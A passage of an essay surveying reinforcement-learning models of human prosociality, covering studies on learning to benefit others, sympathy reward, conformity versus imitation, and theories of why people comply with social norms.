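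Brain damage can selectively disrupt this kind of learning. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* compared 28 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, with 21 patients who had damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Everyone learned to win points for themselves, for another person or for nobody. Relative to rounds in which nobody benefited, the 28 patients were less accurate than both other groups when the points went to another person, and they learned less from better-than-expected outcomes. A general difficulty with learning can't easily explain this result, because it would also have affected the rounds in which nobody benefited.

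Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020), in *Anterior cingulate cortex*, discuss experiments in which Basile and colleagues removed this region, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, from monkeys' brains. The monkeys could no longer learn which new actions rewarded a partner, but they still performed the helpful actions they already knew. The old actions may have had cached values that no longer depended on the partner's reward. If so, an animal can keep behaving generously for some time after the reward that taught it to do so has stopped having any effect.

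According to IPMC, a French research institute, animals that watched others also learned to associate an action with its benefit for someone else, and did not simply copy the action. Disrupting part of the hippocampus during the observation reduced this learning without impairing basic memory or movement. After the same experience, some animals made more helpful choices and others more selfish ones.

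Whether people learn more slowly for others seems to depend on what is at stake. In *When implicit prosociality trumps selfishness*, Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2020) found that people made better choices when learning to protect another person from harm than when learning to protect themselves. If people applied a single weight to others' welfare, someone who learned slowly to win money for a stranger should also learn slowly to spare the stranger pain. People may instead give more weight to others' suffering than to others' gains, or they may pay closer attention when somebody could get hurt.

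### Learning to spare a stranger pain

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) asked which kind of learning people use when their choices can give electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. In each trial, participants first chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to a particular coloured zone, but in about 30 per cent of trials it led to the other zone. Participants then made a second choice within the zone, which led to either a shock or no shock.

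The unusual trials show how a person learns. Suppose the left picture usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone, where the choice ends in a shock. A model-free learner avoids the left picture next time because a shock followed that choice. A model-based learner chooses it again because the danger is in the yellow zone and the left picture usually leads to the blue one.

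The 36 participants in the analysis made 9,792 choices in total, and 10 per cent of the shocks they accumulated were delivered at the end. They used a mixture of model-free and model-based strategies. Their choices were more model-free (p = 0.027), but no less model-based, when the shocks were for the stranger than when they were for themselves. This difference arose because they switched pictures more often after a shock for the stranger than after one for themselves. After trials without a shock, they treated the two recipients alike, so they were probably not simply paying less attention when the outcome was not theirs.

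A shock to a stranger worked as a negative reward, and it affected the participant's next choice more than a shock to the participant did. Reputation and hope of a returned favour are poor explanations, because Lockwood and colleagues made sure that participants never met or learned anything about the stranger. But the experimenters still recorded every choice, so the design doesn't rule out that participants wanted to look decent to them.

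Two later studies examined the same question about rewards. In *Prosocial learning* (Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues, 2023), participants sent imaginary spaceships to trade on two planets, and the profits went to them in one half of the session and to an observer in the other. They repeated a choice after a good outcome 85 per cent of the time when playing for themselves and 81 per cent when playing for the observer, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026), participants played a similar game for themselves and for an anonymous person who would take part later. They earned an average of 662 points for themselves and 624 for the other person.

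| Study | People analysed | What was at stake for the other person | Did planning pay? | Choices for the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood and colleagues | 36 | Shocks to a stranger | No | More model-free, equally model-based |
| Navidi and colleagues | 36 | Money for an observer in the room | Yes | No significant difference |
| Huang and colleagues | 92 | Money for an anonymous later participant | Yes | Less model-based and less model-free |

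The welfare weight can explain much of this disagreement, because model-based planning takes effort. Suppose planning would win 5 extra points but the effort feels as bad as losing 3. Planning is worthwhile if the learner keeps the points. If somebody else gets them and w is 0.5, they are worth only 2.5 to her, so she won't plan. Participants in the study by Huang and colleagues behaved as if they had made this calculation, and the gap in planning was smaller among people who gave others more weight in a separate test of how they divide resources. The shock experiment was designed so that planning did no better than model-free learning, so extra effort could not help participants protect the stranger.

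In the study by Navidi and colleagues, the observer sat about a metre from the player and filled in an evaluation of the player's performance. Wanting a good evaluation could have led players to plan hard even if they gave little weight to others' welfare. The study was also small enough to miss a modest difference, so its null result is weak evidence that people plan as hard for others as for themselves.

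### Money for oneself against pain for another

The weight people give to others' well-being is easier to see when it conflicts directly with their own interests. Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, tested 79 people online and 27 in a brain-scanning experiment. In each block of trials, participants chose between two new symbols. One had an 80 per cent chance of bringing them a high payment and an 80 per cent chance of giving a painful shock to the hand of another person, who was in fact a confederate of the researchers. The other usually brought a low payment and a painless shock. After each choice, participants saw the payment and a video of the confederate's face.

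Participants differed in which symbol they came to prefer. Of the online participants, 29 preferred the considerate symbol, 24 preferred the lucrative one and 26 showed no clear preference. In the scanning experiment, 13 preferred the considerate symbol and only 3 preferred the lucrative one.

Fornari and colleagues asked whether people learn about the money and the shocks separately. A learner could merge them after each trial into a single reward, such as the payment minus w times the pain, and store one value for each symbol. Or she could keep separate estimates of the money and the pain, and combine them only when she chooses. The two learners behave identically as long as both outcomes continue to occur.

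In the online experiment, the researchers therefore used a form of devaluation test. After ten trials, they announced that either the payments or the shocks would stop, then examined the next choice, which participants made before they could experience the change. A learner who stores one merged value for each symbol cannot subtract the missing outcome, so she should choose as before. Participants with a clear preference changed their choices sharply when the outcome that had guided them was removed, and hardly at all when the other one was. In blocks where the same symbol brought both more money and less pain, the announcement had no comparable effect. People evidently hold separate expectations for their own gain and for another person's pain.

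This result also bears on the versions of the formula. Participants who had been choosing the considerate symbol moved away from it once it no longer spared anyone pain. They should have stayed with it if they had simply come to like choosing it, as a cached value or a warm glow attached to that choice would suggest. The money-seekers' behaviour is harder to interpret. When the payments stopped, they chose the considerate symbol less decisively than they had chosen the lucrative one. They may have learned less about the shocks, or some of them may not have minded the shocks much.

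The best-fitting model included a parameter for how each participant weighed money against shocks, which is effectively a welfare weight. This parameter also predicted how much the participant would give up to help someone in a separate task, so it describes more than their choices between symbols.

However, the strength of participants' belief that the confederate really received shocks was unrelated to how considerately they chose. If they wanted to prevent actual pain, those with more doubts should have cared less about the shocks. Perhaps the videos were upsetting enough by themselves, as a film can be when everyone knows that the actors are unhurt. In that case, the participants' reward depended on the pain they saw in the confederate's face, whether or not the hand was really shocked.

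### Learning from how moral choices turn out

Other people's outcomes can also teach a person how to make moral decisions in general. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave participants 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule and simple cost-benefit reasoning favored different options. After each decision, participants read what resulted. For half of them, following the rule always turned out well and cost-benefit reasoning badly, and for the other half it was the reverse. Four experiments had 2,328 participants in all.

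In the first experiment, the share of participants choosing the option favoured by cost-benefit reasoning rose from 51.8 per cent in the first dilemma to 68.2 per cent in the last when such reasoning led to good results. The share fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent when following the rule led to good results.

Maier and colleagues explain the shift with the familiar update rule, applied to strategies instead of actions. After each decision, the learner judges how morally right it was. This judgement, which depends partly on the consequences, serves as the reward and changes the value of relying on rules or on cost-benefit reasoning. In a model-based alternative, the learner estimates how likely each strategy is to succeed. If she starts with no leaning either way, and cost-benefit reasoning succeeds three times and fails once, a standard estimate of its chance of success is 4/6, or about 0.67.

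The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that people were learning whether to act or to do nothing. They varied the dilemmas so that the rule sometimes required action and sometimes forbade it, and found that many participants had learned about the strategies. The learning carried over to decisions about donating real money. It also appeared in a separate study that participants believed other researchers were running, so a wish to please the experimenters is unlikely to fully explain the results.

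Good outcomes for others seem to have worked as rewards, even though the participants gained nothing themselves and the people they read about were fictional. When they saw the results, 90 per cent of participants reported feeling good or bad. But there is no sign that anyone's welfare weight changed. A person who has always wanted things to go well for others may simply have learned that rules, or calculations, are a better way to bring that about. The strategy would then have instrumental value, based on a concern for others that existed before the first dilemma.

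### How a welfare weight could itself be learned

A more radical possibility is that learning changes w. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes that people hold a separate weight for each kind of person or group and adjust it by reinforcement learning. *How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers*, by the same researchers (Spiteri, Maier and Lieder, 2026), describes the mechanism. When a person gives weight to someone's interests, the weight on that kind of person rises if the interaction goes better than expected and falls if it goes worse.

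A simple rule of this sort would be w ← w + ηδ, where δ is the prediction error after acting on the other person's interests and η is the step size. Suppose the child places a weight of 0.4 on other children, which is too low to make her share. Her father tells her to share anyway, and she expects to end up with 2. The next day the boy gives her 2 in return, bringing her discounted total to 3.8. The prediction error is 1.8, and with η = 0.1 her weight rises to 0.58. She will now share with a child she will never meet again, because 2 + 2 × 0.58 = 3.16, which is more than 3.

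Her concern for other children then has an instrumental origin, because her own benefit raised the weight. But when she shares with the new child, she expects nothing back, and his gain is part of her reward. In this respect, her concern is like a conditioned reinforcer, and on this theory it should also fade if other children repeatedly disappoint her. If it lasted through years of disappointment, it would have become independent of the benefits that produced it.

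The theory also has to specify what makes an interaction go well. If only the learner's own payoff counts, her concern for others comes entirely from self-interest. If the other person's gain counts too, she needs some concern before she can learn more, and the learning could reinforce itself, because a higher w makes every act of helping more rewarding, which raises w again. Spiteri and colleagues seem to allow for both. Their account of markets relies on mutually beneficial exchange, but in their wider project they suppose that people's concern expands when they attend to how their actions affected distant others and empathise with them.

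The evidence so far comes from simulations and from patterns they can reproduce. Simulated learners acquired more concern for others in market environments, which rewarded cooperation with strangers, than in environments that rewarded exploitation. This matches two findings described by Spiteri and colleagues. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, people who depended more on markets gave more money to anonymous strangers. In another study, Delia Baldassarri dropped nearly 1,000 stamped letters in 188 Italian towns. People in towns with higher employment rates were more likely to post them, whether the name on the envelope was Italian or foreign.

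The simulations show that learned weights could produce such patterns. However, people who already trust strangers may find it easier to build markets, and effective courts might encourage both trade and trust. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand, who placed some participants in an environment where cooperation was advantageous and others in one where it was not. The first group was afterwards more generous to new people in new situations. But a habit of cooperating, stored as a cached value, could have the same effect without changing how much participants cared about anyone.

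### Sympathy and the option of looking away

However a person acquires a welfare weight, her brain has to produce the reward from what she sees or believes, because she cannot receive another person's feelings directly. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an artificial mind modelled on the brain might work, has built an account of human concern around this fact. He proposes that inborn circuits produce a "sympathy reward", which is positive when a friend or an admired person seems happy and negative when that person seems to suffer. Its strength depends on how important the person feels to the observer. If the observer regards the person as an enemy, the sign reverses and the enemy's suffering becomes pleasant.

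Some evidence suggests that the reward people get from another person's well-being depends on their attitude to that person. In an experiment that Lockwood describes, participants watched two contestants play a card game for money. One contestant had made a good impression on them and the other a bad one. Activity in several brain regions tracked how differently participants responded to the two contestants' wins. A formula with the same fixed w for everybody could not represent this difference.

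Byrnes also argues that the reward must respond to thoughts as well as sights. He compares sympathy to a fear of spiders. If a spider were unpleasant only while it was visible, a person would soon learn to relieve the feeling by closing her eyes. The fear protects her only if believing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant too. Likewise, sympathy must be able to respond to a friend's suffering when the friend is in another town.

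Even so, the learner can gain by looking away. Suppose the boy cries when he sees the child eating her treat, so that what she sees in his face counts as −2, and her welfare weight is 0.4. If she keeps the treat and watches him, her reward is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. If she shares it, she gets 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. But if she keeps it and turns her back, she gets 3. She would share instead if her welfare weight were above 0.5.

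Greater sympathy doesn't always lead to helping. Suppose the boy has hurt his knee, and helping him would lower her own reward from 3 to 2 but could at best stop him crying. Her total reward is then 2 for helping, 3 − 2w for watching, and 3 for turning away. Greater sympathy lowers only the reward for watching, so turning away is best for any positive w.

A reward for the boy's actual welfare would not have this flaw, since he goes on crying whichever way she faces. The closest a brain can come is a reward based on what she believes about him. Turning her back would then not help as long as she knew he was still crying, but she could still avoid the negative reward by thinking about him differently. Byrnes suggests that people persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine, doesn't matter, or is an enemy, or that they stop seeing the sufferer as a person.

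The experiments with shocks give some evidence of how far people do this. In the study by Lockwood and colleagues, participants never met the stranger but still changed their choices after giving that person a shock, so they did not need to see a suffering face. In the study by Fornari and colleagues, people who preferred the money were less accurate when asked which symbol led to shocks than when asked which led to money, which could be a sign of motivated inattention. But activity in the brain regions that respond to the sight of others' pain tracked unexpected shocks regardless of what people preferred. Activity did vary with preference in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where many researchers look for a common scale of reward. People who preferred the money seem to have registered the pain but given it less weight. Both experiments presented the outcome after each choice, though,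 so neither can show how many people would have avoided finding out.

Byrnes thinks it is harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety can hold a person's attention against her will, and that love and a general interest in other people also play a part. He thinks approval reward contributes too, because it is pleasant to imagine being admired for one's compassion. He uses the same reward to explain why people often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before they knew about it, which the end of an unpleasant feeling cannot explain.

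With so many rewards available, the account becomes difficult to test. For example, many people feel compassion for a wounded enemy, although the account implies that his pain should please them. Byrnes replies that a person's view of someone can flip between friend and enemy within a second or two, depending on what she attends to. That may be true, but then the theory makes a prediction only if researchers can measure how she sees him independently of how she reacts. Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments could settle such questions, because any result would be easy to explain.

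## Reward from doing what others do and from following norms

A child who cares nothing for the boy beside her may still share her treat because the other children are sharing theirs. If she finds matching them rewarding, her reward is

r = m + u·c

where m is her own payoff, c is the number of people whose choice she matches, and u is the conformity reward for each match. Suppose two other children are sharing. Keeping brings her 3 and sharing brings 2 + 2u, so she will learn to share if u is above 0.5. If the other two keep their treats, keeping brings 3 + 2u and sharing only 2. A conformity reward therefore teaches whatever the people around the learner happen to do, kind or cruel.

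### Why people do what others do

People can have other reasons for matching a group. Other people's choices can be informative. If everyone else at the table leaves the toffee, it may be stale. Seeing this changes the child's estimate of her own payoff m but adds no new kind of reward. Groups also punish people who stand out, which gives matching instrumental value. If the others would tease her for keeping her treat, and teasing counts as −2, keeping it is worth only 1 to her and sharing is better.

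People may conform because they think others are right or because they want to fit in. *ERP correlates of social conformity in a line judgment task* calls these informational and normative conformity, and describes them as hard to disentangle. In Solomon Asch's experiments, published in 1951, for example, participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing several of Asch's confederates give a plainly wrong answer. Someone who repeated that answer might have doubted her own perception or feared looking odd.

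People might also copy without any reward for matching. Seeing an action could make a person readier to perform it, as happens with yawning. *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* describes simulations by Franz and Matthews that compared groups of learners who relied on reinforcement alone with groups who were also drawn to behaviour they had seen. With reinforcement alone, the more common behaviour ended up only 8 percentage points ahead of the less common one. When the learners were also drawn to what they saw, the gap was 96 points, even though none of them received a reward for being like the others.

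An experimenter can remove the first two reasons by telling participants exactly what they will get from each option and by keeping their choices private. Separating a conformity reward from copying is much harder, because both lead the child to share when the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes a proposed "conformity bias", an evolved tendency to adopt what most people in a community do, which would help newcomers pick up useful local knowledge. That tendency could work through either a reward or copying, so the evolutionary explanation doesn't distinguish between them.

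### Brain activity after disagreement with a group

Much of the case for a conformity reward comes from brain scans. In *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) asked participants to rate women's faces, then showed them a rating presented as a group's average. When participants rated the faces again, their ratings moved towards the group's. Disagreement with the group raised activity in the rostral cingulate zone, which responds to conflict, and lowered it in part of the ventral striatum, where activity tracks prediction errors about ordinary rewards. The size of this response predicted whether a participant would later conform. Klucharev and colleagues compared it to a prediction error, as if the participant had expected to agree and had missed a reward.

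Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011) had participants rate faces, showed them their peers' ratings, and then showed them the faces again. On the second viewing, activity in the ventral striatum and another region linked to reward was higher for faces that peers had rated above the participant's own rating, and lower for faces that peers had rated below it. This suggests that the peers' ratings changed how participants valued the faces, and not merely what they were willing to say.

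Agreeing with others can activate the same part of the brain as ordinary reward. Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010), in *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, scanned 28 adults as they learned which pieces of music two expert reviewers preferred. Agreeing with both experts activated a part of the ventral striatum that also responded when participants received a token for music they wanted.

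These results have a simpler explanation. Suppose a woman gives a face 5 out of 10, then moves her rating 30 per cent of the way towards the group's. If the group gives the face 7, her rating rises to 5.6, and if the group gives it 3, her rating falls to 4.4. In both cases she corrects an error, using a rule with the same form as the learning rule for reward, but the group's rating is a number she adjusts towards and doesn't have to be rewarding.

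With a conformity reward, disagreeing by 2 points would be equally unrewarding whether the group's rating was higher or lower, so the face should lose some appeal in both cases. Zaki and colleagues instead found activity that rose in one case and fell in the other. Mistry and Liljeholm (2019), in *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity*, point out that error correction would produce this pattern but a reward for agreement would not.

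Activity in the ventral striatum is also an unreliable sign of reward, because the region responds to surprising and unpleasant events too. *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits* (2019) reports results that only partly match the original findings. Activity in the striatum rose when participants agreed with the group but did not fall when they disagreed, and disagreement had no effect on the cingulate zone. A conformity reward could explain the rise after agreement, but relief at having got the answer right could explain it equally well.

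*Testing the reinforcement learning hypothesis of social conformity* (Levorsen, Ito and colleagues, 2021) compared conformity directly with ordinary reward learning. Disagreement with a group and errors in predicting ordinary rewards affected overlapping brain areas, but the detailed patterns of activity within those areas differed. A single area can contain many groups of cells with different functions, so the overlap that had impressed earlier researchers was weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Agreement could still be rewarding, but the brain scans cannot show that it is without evidence from behaviour.

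### Paying to agree with strangers

Mistry and Liljeholm measured the value of agreement by what people would give up for it. Thirty students learned which of six slots on a game board paid an imaginary dollar 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the time. They then chose between pairs of slots, seeing each time which slot each of six previous gamblers had chosen. A computer had generated the gamblers' choices so that five or six of them always favoured the same slot.

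The best-fitting model added a conformity reward to the expected payoff. The estimated value of joining a unanimous group averaged $0.39 but varied greatly between participants. A slot that paid half the time was worth $0.50 + $0.39 = $0.89 if all six gamblers had chosen it, compared with $0.80 for the best slot without support. A slot that paid 20 per cent of the time was worth only $0.59 with the same support. An average participant would therefore lean towards the group's choice if it lowered the expected payoff by 30 cents, but not if it lowered it by 60.

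Participants chose the worse slot more often when the majority had chosen it. When both slots paid equally well, they followed the majority 66 per cent of the time. At the end, 97 per cent of their estimates of the odds were within 0.1 of the true probability, so they had little need to use the gamblers' choices as information. Participants with less accurate estimates did not conform more, but this is weak evidence because nearly everyone was accurate. Looking at the gamblers' choices may also have taken less effort than recalling the odds, and the 30 cents at stake were hypothetical, so they were easy to give up.

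A second experiment, with another 30 students, tested whether agreement could make something else appealing. Participants watched six named gamblers, three of whom always sided with the majority and three of whom always went against it. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the conformists' likability between 6.2 and 6.9 on average, and the dissenters' between 3.7 and 3.9. The value of the gamblers' choices had no clear effect on the ratings. When participants then chose between new slots with unknown odds, they preferred a conformist's recommendation to an equally successful dissenter's 69 per cent of the time.

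Mistry and Liljeholm conclude that agreement is rewarding enough for its value to transfer to the people associated with it. But a gambler's choices are also evidence about the gambler. Someone who always opposes the majority may seem contrary or incompetent, which is a reason to dislike him and to ignore his advice about an unfamiliar slot. An earlier experiment they describe partly avoids this problem. Participants judged court cases and afterwards liked courtrooms less if a unanimous jury there had disagreed with them. Agreement did not make a courtroom more likable, however, so the experiment is better evidence that disagreement is unpleasant than that agreement is rewarding.

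### Three learners and a losing gamble

Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, tried to separate a conformity reward from copying by looking for something that a reward should change and copying should not. They ran two online studies, with 359 people in the analysis. Participants played in groups of three real players. On each of 120 gambling trials, all three saw the same two abstract shapes and privately chose one. They then saw everyone's choices and the amount that each shape would have paid. The computer reduced the lower amount to zero, so a player won either the higher amount or nothing. Each player received a real bonus based on three randomly chosen trials.

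Both shapes on a trial drew their payoffs from the same distribution, which averaged either $4.50 or $2. The other players therefore knew nothing useful about which shape was better, and this was clear from the feedback. Agreement did not affect anyone's payment either.

Mauter and Liljeholm compared three learning rules. In the notation used above, a learner who responds only to money updates the value of a shape by the standard rule:

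V ← V + α(m − V)

A learner with a conformity reward adds agreement to the money before learning from it:

V ← V + α(m + u·c − V)

An imitator keeps two numbers for each shape, an estimate of the money, Vₘ, and a tendency to copy, V꜀. It learns them separately and adds them together when choosing:

Vₘ ← Vₘ + α(m − Vₘ)

V꜀ ← V꜀ + β(c − V꜀)

Here β is the learning rate for copying. V꜀ changes in the same way as a learned value, but Mauter and Liljeholm treat it as a readiness to repeat what others did that is not itself pleasant or rewarding.

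Suppose a player chooses a shape that she expects to pay $2. Both other players choose it too, so c is 2, but the shape pays nothing. For simplicity, let both learning rates be 0.2 and let u be 1.

If she responds only to money, the shape's value falls to 2 + 0.2 × (0 − 2) = 1.6. With a conformity reward, she receives 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, which is what she expected, so the value stays at 2. If she is an imitator, her estimate of the money falls to 1.6, but her tendency to copy rises from 0 to 0.2 × (2 − 0) = 0.4, so the total is again 2. If both other players had chosen the other shape, the value would have been 1.6 under every rule.

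The conformity reward and imitation thus have the same effect on her next choice. With these settings, they would also have the same effect on every later choice, because adding the imitator's two equations gives the equation for the conformity reward. The two rules have different effects if money and agreement have different learning rates, or if u is not 1.

The experiment therefore included a background colour, which players could not copy from one another. After everyone had chosen, both shapes took on the same colour, which depended on the player's result and on whether the others had agreed with her. For example, one colour appeared when she lost and both others had agreed, and another when she lost and both had disagreed. The colour did not help her choose a shape, but it regularly accompanied whatever reward she received. If agreement is rewarding, the colour that accompanies it should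 become more appealing, as a conditioned reinforcer does. The table shows the values after one losing trial, starting from 2 for the shape and 0 for the colour.

| Learner | Shape, if all agreed | Shape, if both others disagreed | Colour, if all agreed | Colour, if both others disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Conformity reward | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Imitation | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

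### Money changed the colours and agreement did not

Among the 119 people analyzed in the first study, those who had lost with a shape were more likely to choose it again if both other players had also chosen it than if both had chosen the alternative. The difference was probably between 1 and 15 percentage points. Money alone cannot explain this conformity, since the shape had paid nothing in both cases.

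Participants' responses to the colours showed no sign of a conformity reward. On test trials without feedback, participants showed no significant preference between colours that had accompanied agreement and colours that had accompanied disagreement. They also rated how pleasant the colours were before and after the game. Ratings rose for colours that had accompanied winning relative to those that had accompanied losing, but agreement made no significant difference.

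Mauter and Liljeholm thought agreement might be more rewarding when people do something good together, so in the second study half of the 240 participants played for a charity of their choice, while the other half played the original game. Again, neither group showed a significant preference for the colours associated with agreement.

In both studies, the imitation rule predicted participants' choices of shapes better than the conformity reward did, and adding a conformity reward to the imitation rule brought no improvement. These comparisons alone are weak evidence about whether agreement is rewarding. The imitation rule can use different learning rates for copying and for money, which were 0.13 and 0.05 in the best fit to the first study, but the rule with a conformity reward has to use a single rate for both. A person who found agreement rewarding but kept separate expectations for agreement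 and for money would follow equations of the same form as the imitator's. Fornari and colleagues found that people do seem to keep separate expectations for money and for another person's pain. The evidence that distinguishes imitation from a conformity reward therefore has to come mainly from the colours.

The colour preferences and pleasantness ratings may not be sensitive enough to detect a conformity reward, since even money affected them inconsistently. In the second study, participants preferred the colours of winning to those of losing only when the other players had disagreed with them, and in the charity group the pleasantness ratings did not consistently follow money or agreement. Any conformity reward was also probably small. When Mauter and Liljeholm fitted the rule with a conformity reward to the first study, u averaged 0.08. If the payoffs entered that rule in dollars, agreement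 with both other players was worth about 16 cents, whereas a typical win was worth several dollars. The results count against a conformity reward as large as the monetary one, but measures that only just detected a win of several dollars could easily have missed a reward worth 16 cents.

Mauter and Liljeholm do not rule out a social reward. They suggest that unanimous agreement may make being right less satisfying, which would explain why winning alone had more effect on the colours than winning together. They also note that the groups were small, that players never met and that nobody could lose much money. Agreement might become rewarding when a person faces ridicule or exclusion, though part of its appeal would then come from avoiding sanctions.

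The 2019 and 2026 results are less contradictory than they appear. In 2019, agreement affected how much participants liked particular people, whose behaviour gave reasons to like or dislike them. The effect did not appear in 2026 with colours, which gave no such reasons. The courtroom result is harder to explain, because a courtroom is not responsible for what its jury thinks. Disagreeing with twelve jurors about someone's guilt may be more unpleasant than disagreeing with two strangers about a shape.

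### Following a rule when nobody is watching

A norm can require something that nobody else is doing. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) defines a norm as a rule about what is required, permitted or forbidden that holds independently of any law or institution. If complying with a norm is rewarding, the child receives an extra reward n whenever she obeys the rule to share treats. Sharing is then worth 2 + n, and she will share if n is above 1, whatever the other children do.

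Sripada and Stich argue that people are motivated to comply with norms as ultimate ends. They expect people to comply to some extent even when doing so is unlikely to bring gain, future favours or a better reputation, and they are unlikely to be caught if they don't. They do not claim that people always comply. Someone may be motivated to follow a rule and still give in to a stronger temptation. In the formula, this means that n was too small.

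Some of the evidence comes from everyday life. The economist Robert Frank points out that people tip at highway restaurants they will never revisit, return lost wallets full of cash and don't litter on deserted beaches. Anthropologists and sociologists add that people who have learned their group's moral rules tend to follow them for life, without needing to be threatened each time.

Sripada and Stich give more weight to economic experiments than to everyday examples, because it is too easy to invent a selfish motive for an everyday example. They cite games in which people often cooperate with an anonymous partner whom they know they will meet only once. They also describe an experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2002) in which 240 people, in groups of four, each received 20 units of money to keep or invest in a group project. Every unit invested returned 0.4 units to each of the four members.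 If everyone invested everything, each person ended up with 32 units, but a person who kept all 20 while the other three invested everything ended up with 44.

Investing a unit costs the investor 0.6, so a purely selfish player invests nothing. A player who finds complying with a norm of fairness rewarding will invest if that reward is more than 0.6 per unit. But a player who gives the other members' welfare a weight of w may also invest. Each unit brings the three of them 1.2 in total, so this player will invest if 0.4 + 1.2w is more than 1, which means w is above 0.5. The tip and the wallet are ambiguous in the same way, because the tip benefits the waiter and returning the wallet benefits its owner. Sripada and Stich also cite the psychologist Daniel Batson's finding that people help others as an end in itself, especially when they feel empathy. That supports a reward from other people's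 well-being at least as much as a reward from obeying a rule.

The clearest evidence would come from norms that benefit nobody in particular. Sripada and Stich observe that norms govern worship, dress and the disposal of the dead, and that they vary widely between societies. Concern for others' welfare does not explain why a person living alone would still follow the food rules she grew up with. Picking up one's own litter on a lonely beach is closer to such a case than the wallet example is, although the person may be thinking of the next visitor.

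In one condition of the experiment, Fehr and Gächter also let players punish one another after each round, at a cost of 1 unit to the punisher and 3 to the player punished. The groups changed after every round and everyone was anonymous, so punishers could not benefit if the players they punished behaved better later. Even so, 84.3 per cent of participants punished someone at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 per cent did so five times or more. In the simulations by Morris and colleagues, an inherited reward for retaliating is advantageous because the thief learns to stop robbing that victim, whereas in this experiment any improvement in behaviour helped only strangers. Haidt and his colleagues found something similar when they offered people alternative endings to films about wrongdoing. Viewers preferred endings in which the wrongdoer suffered and knew why. They rejected an ending in which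 he felt genuine remorse and became a better person, even though he would then no longer have been a threat.

### Whether norms have a motivation of their own

Sripada and Stich suggest that people are born with a system for norms. One part detects a norm, infers what it requires, and passes this information to a second part. The second part stores the norm, detects when it applies, and motivates people to obey it and punish those who don't. On this account, a child who has stored the rule about treats does not need to learn by trial and error that sharing is worthwhile.

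Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, asks where the motivation to follow norms comes from, and begins by distinguishing internalized norms from incentivized ones. A driver who loves speed but keeps to a limit of 55 miles an hour only to avoid a fine has an incentivized norm. She speeds up if the limit rises to 80, or if she enters a stretch of road that she knows has no police. A driver who had internalized the rule against speeding would still feel motivated to obey it there.

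Kelly considers several explanations of why people are motivated to follow an internalized norm. The motivation might come from a basic emotion, such as disgust at forbidden food or anger at a cheat. It might also come from other sources, including desires and young children's tendency to imitate adults, sometimes down to pointless details. Emotions and norms might both be built from something simpler, such as raw pleasant and unpleasant feeling. Or norms might have a basic motivation of their own, which the mind can attach to any rule. Kelly doesn't choose between these views, but he suggests that researchers could support the last one by finding similar motivation in other animals or by ruling out the other sources one by one.

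The motivation to follow a norm can come from an existing emotion without being instrumental. If a child finds breaking a rule disgusting, she doesn't obey it to get something else, even though disgust existed before the rule did. But if a norm depends on disgust, people's motivation to follow it should fade when the disgust wears off, whereas a norm with its own motivation should keep its influence.

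If people follow norms partly by imitating others, compliance may not need a reward. Kelly writes that internalized norms can activate behaviour directly, without practical reasoning, so a person often has to hold herself back to break one. Similarly, the imitator's tendency to copy in Mauter and Liljeholm's experiment adds to the value of a choice without being a reward. Kelly points out that punishment is harder to explain by imitation, because a child can learn to punish by copying only if she has seen others do it. He allows that obeying and punishing might have different sources.

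The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that children need an inborn system for norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2024 that children first behave in line with norms through general-purpose learning, including learning from other people. Most later acquire a special skill for thinking and talking about what is allowed, but they get it from their culture, as they get reading or chess. In the example of the treat, adults smile when the child shares and frown when she doesn't, and the update rule is enough to teach her to share. Matteo Colombo proposed in 2014 that the brain stores norms as maps of what is rewarding in different environments, so the child would know the norm in roughly the way a rat knows a maze.

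Children in different societies acquire very different norms. By the age of nine, children in 15 small-scale societies already showed much of the variation in cooperation and fairness found among adults there. General learning can explain this, and so can Sripada and Stich's theory, in which only the system for acquiring norms is inborn and the child learns the norms themselves. The two accounts differ more over what happens when other people stop showing approval and disapproval.

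### Three places where a norm can enter a decision

Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, use reinforcement learning to state such differences precisely. They ask whether a norm changes the reward for an outcome or action, the cached value of an action, or the person's beliefs about what an action will lead to.

Suppose the child finds a treat in an empty room, and the rule is to leave half for whoever comes next. Taking it all is worth 3 to her and leaving half is worth 2. Nobody will know if she breaks the rule. She knows that only a cleaner will come today and will throw away whatever is left, so leaving half will benefit nobody.

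If the norm affects her behavior through her beliefs about consequences, she has obeyed it until now because she expected a scolding. The scolding counts as −2, which lowers the value of taking everything from 3 to 1. Once she knows she won't be scolded, the value returns to 3 and she immediately takes everything.

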